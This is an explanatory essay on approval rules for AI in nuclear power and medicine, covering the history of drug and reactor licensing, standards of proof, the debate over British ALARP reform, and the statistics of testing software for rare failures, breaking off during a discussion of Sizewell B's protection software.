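# Proof of Safety Before Use: Approval Rules and Regulatory Sandboxes for AI in Nuclear Power and Medicine

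## Why some products must be shown safe before they are used

Premarket approval, or prior approval, is a rule that nobody may sell or operate a product until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it. It covers medicines, many medical devices and nuclear reactors. Most other products can be sold without permission, and their makers can be held liable later if the products hurt somebody. The approval rules were written decades before companies began building artificial intelligence into products that need approval, using it to design them, and using it to produce the evidence that regulators read.

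Even under the sell-first system, the law can require products to be safe. In the United States, cosmetics must be safe for their intended use, and companies that sell dietary supplements must ensure that those are safe too. But neither needs approval, and firms can market many supplements without even notifying the US Food and Drug Administration, according to the FDA's guide for consumers. The two systems can therefore require the same degree of safety, but they differ in who has to show it and when. Under the sell-first system, the remedies are lawsuits, recalls and seizures, which all start when the product is already in people's homes. That delay is tolerable for a wobbly chair, but much less so for a poisonous product.

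### How approval came to medicines, devices and reactors

In June 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol. The laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was toxic before the company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" across the country. Diethylene glycol causes kidney failure, and according to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

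Selling an untested drug was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Had the company called it a "solution", the agency would have had no charge to bring. Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the drug, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. All the deaths came from those six gallons, and at the same rate the full batch would have killed some 4,000 people. A few simple animal tests would have shown beforehand that the drug was poisonous, as Ballentine pointed out, and so would a search of the medical journals.

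In 1938, after five years of delay, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history. The rule was weaker than it sounds because a company could start selling 60 days after it filed its papers unless the FDA objected, so a drug could go on sale because an overworked reviewer had done nothing. Drug makers also routinely sent new medicines to doctors and asked them to try them on patients, according to *50 Years*, Clarke's article for the anniversary of the law that ended this arrangement.

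The thalidomide case tested both weak points. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the sedative, and doctors widely prescribed it for morning sickness, when an application to sell it in the United States reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer. Kelsey judged the safety data incomplete and kept refusing approval despite pressure from the company. In 1961 reports began to link the drug to severe birth defects. It caused more than 10,000 of them worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The United States escaped more narrowly than most accounts suggest, since about 20,000 patients there had taken thalidomide in what amounted to an unregulated trial. The approval rule did not prevent this because it governed sales, and these patients had received the pills without a sale.

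The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 closed both gaps. A new drug now needed an affirmative decision from the FDA, which had 180 days to evaluate the application. The maker had to show through well-controlled clinical studies that the drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also tightened control over trials and required patients' informed consent, according to the FDA's *Part III*. Britain followed with a voluntary scheme in 1964, but compulsory regulation under the Medicines Act 1968 did not start until September 1971, according to the IMMDS Review's *Annex H*, a chronology from a British inquiry into the safety of medicines and devices.

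Congress began requiring proof of safety for medical devices a generation later than for medicines. The 1938 act banned misbranded and adulterated devices but did not make anyone prove a device safe before selling it. Tarver (2026), who heads the FDA's device centre, recalls in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* that injuries from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, helped push Congress to pass the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Devices range from tongue depressors, which don't warrant clinical trials, to heart valves, so the amendments sorted them into three classes by risk rather than simply copying the drug rules. Makers of the riskiest devices generally need full approval. Makers of moderate-risk devices can usually show instead that theirs is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, meaning as safe and effective. Most low-risk devices need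 no review.

Nuclear power in the United States developed differently, because the licensing requirement came before the industry. A 1946 law had given the government a virtual monopoly of nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run nuclear plants if they had a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, so American firms were never free to build power reactors without one. But Congress had told the same commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. By 1974 critics and supporters of the industry agreed that one agency should not do both, according to *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, and the NRC took over its regulatory work in January 1975.

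Britain passed its first nuclear licensing law in 1959, two years after a fire in a reactor at Windscale. Today the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to install or operate a reactor on a site without a nuclear site licence. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the act also makes operators liable for injury and damage from a nuclear accident, even if they were not at fault, for claims made up to 30 years afterwards, and requires them to carry insurance or other cover. British nuclear operators are therefore subject to both approval beforehand and liability afterwards, which are often presented as alternatives.

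### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

In all of these schemes, the developer produces the evidence and somebody else judges it. The FDA reviews the results of companies' laboratory, animal and human tests. It does not develop or test products itself, except that it checks batches of some vaccines and other biological products. The European Medicines Agency says that most of the evidence it reviews comes from studies the developer has paid for. British nuclear law requires the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for an installation's safety, to produce the evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), a panel reviewing the British rules, traced this to the principle that those who create risks are responsible for managing them.

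A company that stands to make a fortune from a product also supplies the evidence used to judge it, so it may be tempted to fake or distort the data. Regulators respond by setting rules for how studies are run and recorded, carrying out inspections, and having more than one person evaluate the evidence. For each new medicine, the European Medicines Agency's committee appoints two of its members, from different countries, to evaluate the application independently, and a third to check their reasoning. These measures make the data harder to fake or distort, but regulators still depend on the developer to supply it.

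| Body | What it judges | How it can stop use |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), United States | Approves new medicines and the riskiest devices; clears moderate-risk devices | Withdraws approvals, orders device recalls, bans devices |
| European Medicines Agency (EMA), European Union | Assesses most new medicines and recommends a decision; the European Commission takes it | Recommends that the Commission restrict or suspend a medicine |
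| Notified bodies, European Union | Certify that higher-risk devices meet EU law | Suspend or withdraw certificates; national authorities take devices off the market |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), United Kingdom | Licenses medicines; oversees the bodies that certify devices | Suspends medicine licences, removes unsafe devices from the market |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), United States | Licenses civil reactors and the use of nuclear materials | Suspends or revokes licences, orders a plant to shut down |
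| Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Great Britain | Licenses nuclear sites and consents to key steps on them | Withholds consent, directs the operator to stop an activity |

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies assess medical devices and their manufacturers. Each is designated by a member state, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2021) explains, and the manufacturers are its customers. Britain has the same arrangement but calls them approved bodies. The MHRA does not certify devices, and manufacturers can certify their own low-risk devices.

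Regulators also keep checking after the first approval. According to ONR, a company with a site licence still needs separate permission to start nuclear construction. The licence conditions also let the regulator set hold points, which are stages the operator may not go beyond without consent. Medicines regulators likewise keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. Britain's nuclear arrangements are about to change. The government has accepted a proposal for a new Commission for Nuclear Regulation, but it is still unclear how much of ONR's licensing work the commission will take over, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026).

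### The basic terms

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Risk is the chance that it will do so in a given situation, usually considered together with how severe the harm would be. Spent reactor fuel is a hazard wherever it is, but the risk from it is far lower under several metres of water than on an open lorry. Approval rules mostly address risk, because many products would no longer be useful if the hazard were removed.

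The burden of proof determines whether the developer or the regulator must produce the evidence. In 1937 it lay with the FDA, which could meet it only by arguing about a word on a label. The 1938 act moved the burden to the manufacturer. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the regulator approves a product. The 1962 amendments kept the burden on the manufacturer and raised the standard by requiring controlled studies.

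All of this evidence is specific to the product's intended purpose (in the United States, its intended use), which is what the maker says the product is for. The intended purpose determines which rules apply and what the tests have to cover. A program that groups similar photographs needs no approval if its maker sells it for organizing holiday albums, but much the same program becomes a medical device if its maker sells it for spotting skin cancer.

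Engineers check whether a product was built as specified (verification) and whether it is right for the real task (validation). The elixir would have passed verification. The firm's owner insisted afterwards that "there was no error in the manufacture of the product", which may well have been true, and the liquid looked, smelled and tasted as the company wanted. It killed people because nobody had validated it. In the nuclear industry, the results of both verification and validation go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

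### Where the AI sits

The terms "AI in medicine" and "AI in nuclear power" each cover at least three quite different situations, and a regulator who treats those situations alike will ask the wrong questions.

AI can be part of the product. For example, a hospital may use software that reads brain scans and flags possible strokes, and a power station may use a system that monitors its instruments and warns operators when a pump behaves abnormally. An error by the AI could directly harm the patient or the plant, perhaps within minutes. The evidence of safety must therefore show how the AI itself behaves across the situations in which it will be used.

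AI can also be used to design the product, for example by proposing a molecule that might become a drug or an arrangement of fuel for a reactor core. The design that reaches the regulator may contain no AI. A molecule suggested by a model goes through the same animal studies and clinical trials as one designed by a chemist, and if it is toxic, the trials are just as likely to reveal it. This is the least worrying of the three situations, at least as long as the tests stay independent of the model.

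AI can also produce evidence or paperwork about the product. A drug company might submit a model's prediction that a compound will not harm the liver, in place of an animal study. A reactor developer might have a language model draft chapters of its safety analysis from thousands of engineering documents. A mistake here doesn't change the product, but it gives the regulator wrong information about it. That can be worse than a design error. Toxicity testing is meant to catch a harmful molecule, but if the test result is wrong, the harm may not be discovered until patients take the drug.

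The same model can do two of these jobs. If it lays out a reactor core and also calculates the temperatures that the safety case relies on, any error in how it models heat will affect both the design and the check, so the two will agree despite the error. Asking only whether the finished reactor "contains AI" would miss this problem.

Regulators have begun to use AI too. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the review of complex licence applications among the uses of AI, along with advanced reactor designs and plant monitoring in the industry the agency oversees. (Under an executive order of September 2026, the NRC now calls AI "super intelligence".) One model could therefore help write an application that another helps check.

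Much of the AI for nuclear power and medicine is so new that neither developers nor regulators are sure what would count as good evidence of safety. Several governments have responded with regulatory sandboxes, time-limited schemes in which developers test or discuss a new product under a regulator's supervision.

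## How much proof is enough

No regulator requires a mathematical proof of safety, which would rule out every exception. A clinical trial or a reactor test can only make it less likely that a dangerous fault has gone unnoticed. Legislators therefore had to decide how much evidence is enough, and they mostly set the standard in a few words that are open to interpretation.

| Product | Operative words | What they require |
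|---|---|---|
| New medicine, United States | "substantial evidence" of effectiveness | Well-controlled studies that would persuade qualified experts that the drug works |
| High-risk device, United States | "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness | Valid scientific evidence that probable benefits outweigh probable risks |
| Reactor, United States | "adequate protection" of public health and safety | A level of safety that the NRC sets without weighing cost |
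| Nuclear site or other workplace, Great Britain | "so far as is reasonably practicable" | Reducing risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it gains |

For drugs, "substantial evidence" sets how sure experts must be that the drug works. Congress defined it in 1962 as evidence from which they could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The nuclear standard, "adequate protection", sets how safe a plant must be, but Congress never defined it. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC must set that level without regard to cost, although it may consider cost when deciding whether to require more. The court also accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. The standard for medical devices depends on how much the patient stands to benefit, so the FDA can approve a heart pump that kills some of its users at a rate it would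 not accept for a cosmetic implant.

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers call the result ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". This standard is about effort, so it doesn't correspond to any single level of safety. An old plant may lawfully run at a risk that would be unlawful in a new one, because adding a safety system to a finished building costs far more than including it in the design. The Act is also unusually explicit about the burden of proof. If prosecutors show that a risk existed, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

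### Why the developer carries the burden

None of this wording explains why developers should have to produce evidence before anyone uses their product, when the makers of ladders don't. The case for it rests on five premises:

1. The harm that the product could do is grave or hard to undo.
2. The people exposed to it cannot judge its safety themselves.
3. The developer knows most about the product and gains from selling it.
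4. Tests before use can reveal the harm.
5. The delay costs less than the harm it avoids.

The severity of possible harm can't by itself justify requiring approval before use. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, yet carmakers certify their own models and no agency approves them before sale. But a steering fault usually shows up in the first few crashes, and a recall can then protect most other drivers. In contrast, thalidomide had injured thousands of children before doctors traced the injuries to the drug. Requiring approval makes most sense when the harm would be widespread or irreversible by the time anyone recognized it.

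People at risk from a drug or a reactor can't always rely on the doctor or power company that chose it to keep them safe. A doctor who gives a drug to forty patients can't notice that it raises their chance of a heart attack from 2% to 3%, and people who live downwind of a reactor may not have chosen it.

The third premise seems to count against company testing as well as for it, because the company with the most to gain also has the most reason to distort the results. A government laboratory would be more neutral, but it would have to spend public money on every hopeless idea submitted, and it would still need the company to explain how the product worked. More importantly, a company that doesn't carry the burden of proof may do better by not looking for problems. Massengill ran no toxicity tests on its elixir in 1937, so it had no bad results to hide. If a company needs evidence to sell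 its product, it no longer profits from ignorance, although it still has a reason to distort the evidence.

Tests before use miss many rare or slow harms, but a test doesn't have to catch everything to be worth requiring. Testing the elixir on a few animals would have been enough to reveal the danger. This only partly answers the objection, because if no affordable test can tell a safe product from a dangerous one, requiring proof amounts to a ban, and the regulator should defend it as a ban.

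Delaying approval of a good drug can kill patients who need it, and those deaths matter as much as deaths caused by a bad drug. The size of both losses depends on the product, so there is no general answer to how much delay is justified.

The argument for approval is fairly weak for an AI note-taker, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Most of its mistakes are small, the doctor was in the room and can correct them, and the supplier can test the software on recorded consultations within days. The more serious risk is that a wrong dose or missing allergy goes uncorrected and other doctors rely on the record, particularly once the first doctor has seen two hundred good drafts and stopped reading carefully. The supplier may also know less than the third premise implies if it built the product on another company's language model. Requiring the supplier to run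 realistic tests and publish the results before sale would deal with much of this. A year of official review would probably add little, unless the software also began to suggest diagnoses.

A drug for a fatal disease satisfies the first four premises about as well as any medicine does, but the fifth is doubtful. Patients with months to live can die while waiting for the drug to be approved. But a useless drug can still harm them, because they may lose some of those months and a place in the trial of a better one by taking it. So the developer should keep the burden of proof, but the standard of proof should probably be lower than for a hay fever pill.

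A new reactor could do very grave harm, and its neighbours cannot inspect the core. It is harder to test than a medicine because nobody can run hundreds of full-scale accidents, so much of the evidence has to come from analysis and tests of parts. Delay also does harm, though few of the people affected will ever know. Fingleton (2025) calculated in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, the plant under construction in Somerset, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, assuming the electricity would otherwise come from gas. If it would otherwise come from wind farms, the loss from delay would be much smaller.

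### The two errors

A regulator can err by approving a product that is harmful or useless, or by refusing or delaying one that is good. The first error produces identifiable victims and angry hearings, while people harmed by the second rarely find out. Regulators therefore have a reason to be more cautious than the public interest requires. Fingleton listed this incentive first among the causes of cost and delay in the nuclear sector, where "the system punishes failure but cannot reward success".

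For a trial of a given size, reducing the chance that a useless drug passes increases the chance that an effective one fails. Statisticians control the balance by setting a threshold for the highest chance they will accept of a useless drug passing, usually 2.5%.

Suppose that companies submit 200 drugs for a fatal disease and that half of them work. Each trial is large enough to give a working drug an 80% chance of passing at the usual threshold, where a useless drug has a 2.5% chance. On average, the regulator will approve 2.5 useless drugs and refuse 20 good ones. If it loosens the threshold so that a useless drug has a 20% chance of passing, it will approve 20 useless drugs and refuse only 2.5 good ones on the same trials. Suppose also that patients lose 1,000 years of life for each good drug refused and 100 years, through side effects, for each useless one approved. They would lose 20,250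 years in total under the strict threshold and 4,500 under the loose one.

For a milder condition, patients might lose only 10 years when the regulator refuses a good drug. They would then lose 450 years in total under the strict threshold and 2,025 under the loose one, so the regulator should be strict. The strict threshold would be better even for the fatal disease if an easier test attracted so many weak drugs that only 10 of the 200 worked. Patients would then lose 2,475 years under the strict threshold and 4,050 under the loose one.

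Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, did this calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases. They assumed that a drug entering the trial was as likely to work as not. They based the harm of missing a good drug on the death and disability that each disease caused in the United States, and the harm of approving a useless one on its side effects. They also counted the harm to patients in the trial who received the worse treatment. For each disease, they then found the combination of trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm.

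For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, around ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than usual. The FDA's convention was thus too cautious for some diseases and too permissive for others. The case for varying the threshold looks strong to many kinds of methodologists, but the exact figures are less certain because they assume even odds that a drug works. A threshold of 25% would give companies a reason to submit drugs with much worse odds.

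*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to measure the second error. Peltzman studied the 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness, and found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. Peltzman used the earlier growth of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole fall to the law. Losing those drugs might still have been worthwhile if most of them were useless. Peltzman tested this with sales figures, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing a drug once they found that it didn't work, and found little sign that they had been wasting much money on useless drugs before 1962. Peltzman estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

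Both steps are open to challenge. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had no such law in the 1960s. The number of new drugs for each dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, so something besides the 1962 law was making drugs harder to find. Sales also show only what doctors believed about a drug, and they may have been wrong. When the FDA had outside experts review the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it eventually found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years. Peltzman was probably right that the law deprived patients of some good drugs, but his estimate of the net loss is not reliable.

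Some delay also has nothing to do with the standard of proof. Time in a queue holds up good drugs without producing any evidence that would help identify bad ones. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn led to the loss of at most 56,000.

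### Whether British nuclear rules are too cautious

The same dispute is now under way over British reactors. In 2025 the government asked the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, how to build nuclear projects faster without making them less safe. The Taskforce's final report in November made 47 recommendations. Its main complaint about ALARP was that operators and inspectors had come to concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

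ONR sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are normally unacceptable, and those in the middle are tolerable if they are ALARP. Risks in the lowest band are "broadly acceptable", and inspectors don't press for further reductions, although the operator's legal duty continues. By law, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and this test has turned into a sliding scale. According to Fingleton, the cost must be ten times the benefit at the top of the middle band, but only equal to it at the bottom. An operator could therefore have to spend up to £200,000 to prevent £20,000 worth of harm near the top of the band, but only up to £20,000 near the bottom.

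For members of the public, ONR puts the bottom of that band at a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year from normal operation. The figure is based on British safety policy, which treats a one-in-a-million risk of death per year as broadly acceptable, and on the linear no-threshold model, the international standard for radiation protection. The model assumes that any dose carries a risk proportional to its size, with a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert. Dividing one in a million by 5% per sievert gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts.

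The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Fingleton concluded that the target was far too strict. The comparison with natural radiation is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can't avoid the natural dose, while a company has to justify adding to it. The history of the targets is better evidence that they are too strict. ONR's principles lowered the dose targets in 2006 because typical doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

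The Taskforce also described the British assessment of Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Some inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool because another plant, of a fundamentally different design, limited how high operators could lift fuel. One alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original layout. Hitachi-GE also added expensive air filters that reduced exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, then under the linear model each year of filter operation gives an exposed person about one chance in 200 million of avoiding a fatal cancer.

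Operators sometimes held themselves to stricter standards than inspectors had asked for. One operator told the Taskforce that it had rejected modular construction partly because it thought the regulator would disapprove, but the regulator said it had never been asked. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, by contrast, argued for a more proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

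The Taskforce wanted ministers to define which risks are tolerable, and to direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to. It also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with one of plain proportionality. The law was already unclear, since in 2011 a Supreme Court judge had called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) points out that a change could reach well beyond reactors, because the same duty applies to other employers.

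The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) agreed that the industry had drifted "towards excessive caution without meaningful safety improvements". It promised a panel of experts on tolerable risk and a new legal power for ONR to consider climate, national security and economic growth. But ministers proposed to define gross disproportion in legislation, whereas the Taskforce had wanted to drop it. They also ruled out changing the linear model, the legal dose limits, or the general boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable risk. The government calls the 0.02 target "overly conservative", yet it is keeping both of the numbers that are divided to produce it. The panel therefore can't change the target by recalculating it, but it can recommend that ONR stop deriving targets this way or stop treating them as goals.

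Defenders of the existing rules mostly attacked the evidence for changing them. In response to the Taskforce's interim report, the campaign groups in the ONR-NGO Forum (2025) said the Taskforce had published no evidence for its claims and had ignored other causes of delay, such as poor project management and the complexity of the plants. They suspected that "more proportionate" was a euphemism for "more lenient". They also cited ONR's survey of the people and organisations it deals with, in which 72% called the regulator proportionate and 9% disagreed. At sites where companies were building new reactors, 75% agreed and nobody disagreed.

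That is awkward for a report that blames regulation for so much, but it doesn't refute the Taskforce, because a company that has stopped questioning unnecessary filters may be content with its inspectors. The complaint about evidence is stronger. The final report added case studies but gave no direct references for them, so that contributors could speak openly. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the ramp and the filters were typical. The Taskforce's interim report said that some countries build nuclear projects for about half the British cost, and that regulation "may" explain a substantial part of the difference. Neither claim shows how much cheaper a reactor would be under a looser reading of ALARP.

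Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex went further in a briefing republished in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), objecting that the Taskforce took the case for nuclear power as given and never compared it with cheaper alternatives. This affects the fifth premise because the cost of delaying a reactor depends on what would be built instead. They also argued that the industry has tended to deny risks that later proved real. Prospect's *Time to stop talking and start acting* (2025) took a middle position. The union, which represents staff at both the operators and the regulators, rejected the charge of "systemic regulatory failure" and said that ALARP was "not an exact science", but it too wanted the government to define proportionality. It later welcomed the March plan.

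The reforms are running late. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress by the end of September 2026, and that some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days overdue. The revised principles that ONR inspectors use to judge safety cases are due in December 2026 and are supposed to incorporate the panel's conclusions.

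## What testing can show about rare failures

Some regulatory standards are numerical, such as the one-in-a-million yearly risk of death that British policy treats as broadly acceptable. The most direct way for a developer to show that a system meets such a standard is to run it many times and count the failures. This works well for faults that occur once in a hundred uses, but the failures that matter in a reactor are much rarer, and testing for them can require more trials than anyone could run.

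### The zero-failure calculation

Take a system that shuts down a reactor when something goes wrong. Engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. Call this chance p. The system passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad system can pass by luck, so the tester chooses n to make that luck unlikely, usually 5%:

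(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. To support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the system must get through about 3,000 demands without failing. A claim of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 demands without failure. When p is 5%, n is 59, a number reactor engineers use when they run their accident codes. Testers who want 99% confidence replace the 3 with 4.6.

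For a system that runs all the time, the failure rate is measured per hour instead of per demand. A common requirement for airliner flight controls is no more than one failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

The 95% means that a system whose failure probability is above p would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. Good systems can also fail the test. One with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, ten times better than 1 in 1,000, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 demands.

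If a reactor's protection software fails once in 3,000 test demands and engineers leave the fault alone, the test supports a claim of only about one failure in 630 demands. To claim one in 1,000, they would need about 4,740 demands with no more than one failure. In practice, engineers would repair the fault, and the repair creates a new program. Littlewood (2000) argued in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the conservative approach is to count only the demands since the last repair, because there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do. Under this approach, the count restarts at zero after the repair, even if the failure came on the 2,999th demand.

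IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For the weakest claim at each level, the 3/p rule requires the number of failure-free demands or the failure-free running time listed below.

| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour, if in continuous use | Clean running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
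| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 34,000 years |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard "highly recommends" statistical testing of software at level 4, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability. In practice, developers mostly justify claiming a level by following the development methods the standard lists for it.

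### Why testing runs out

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

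Debugging software until failures are rare enough can take far too long. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, took six programs from an earlier experiment, measured how quickly the failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend to the required rate. They estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and removing each one lowers the failure rate less. Littlewood cites a set of large IBM systems in which about a third of the bugs would each have appeared only once in some 5,000 years of running.

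Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence failure-free operation can justify. If observers start with no opinion about a program and then see it run for 1,000 hours without failure, they should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure. The same formula gives it a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000 hours and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million.

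Neither pair of authors denied that very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini pointed to American telephone switches that had been down for no more than three minutes a year. They argued that nobody can know software is that reliable until it has been in use for a very long time, which is little help to a regulator who must decide beforehand. They also did not think the aviation target of one failure per billion hours was absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure from each system that failed at that rate. Aviation authorities responded by dropping the numerical requirement for software and accepting evidence of good development practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini considered much weaker.

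Butler and Finelli found an exception. About 1.3 years of testing could show that a system meets their target if it handles one input a day in use and each test input takes a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. But many AI systems can be tested much faster than they are used. A hospital program might read a hundred scans a day in use and a million in a weekend on rented computers. The computing time is manageable for such a program, but finding a million realistic scans and the right answer for each is difficult.

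### Programs that fail together

N-version programming seems to offer a way to avoid these enormous tests. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. Suppose there are three versions and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a million demands, and each version needs to be tested on only a few thousand.

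Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether the failures are independent. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and checked their answers against those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

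Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two cases. Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, more than one checked for only one of the two ways in which an angle can show that three points lie on a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

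Programs can fail on the same input even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands. Two programs fail together once in 10,000 demands, which is a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

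Knight and Leveson confined their conclusion to this one application and did not claim that extra versions are useless. The programs were at most 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Later experiments confirmed that versions fail together too often. Littlewood notes that using several still brings some improvement, but measuring it in a given case would again require enormous tests. Butler and Finelli described programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who concluded that the programs were independent would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

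This old argument is relevant again because language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. Versions written by one model, or by several models trained on much the same text, are probably less independent than versions written by 27 students. For the same reason, a hospital that uses one AI to check another may not be getting an independent check.

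### How Sizewell B got its number

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, has two systems that can shut down the reactor automatically. Each has four channels and acts when two of them agree, according to *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992). The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler. Having four channels protects against a broken component but not against a software fault that all four share. This made the software controversial, and in 1991 a minister told Parliament that inspectors would not let the operator use it without an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

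The plant's safety case originally required the primary system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood describes the evidence gathered to support this figure. The operator tested the software intensively and documented how it had been written. Analysts also examined the code with MALPAS, a tool that looks for errors without running the program. This was the largest analysis of its type anyone had attempted, but the tool couldn't handle some of the more complex code. The tests didn't reproduce the mix of demands that the reactor would make, so nobody could use the results in the zero-failure formula.

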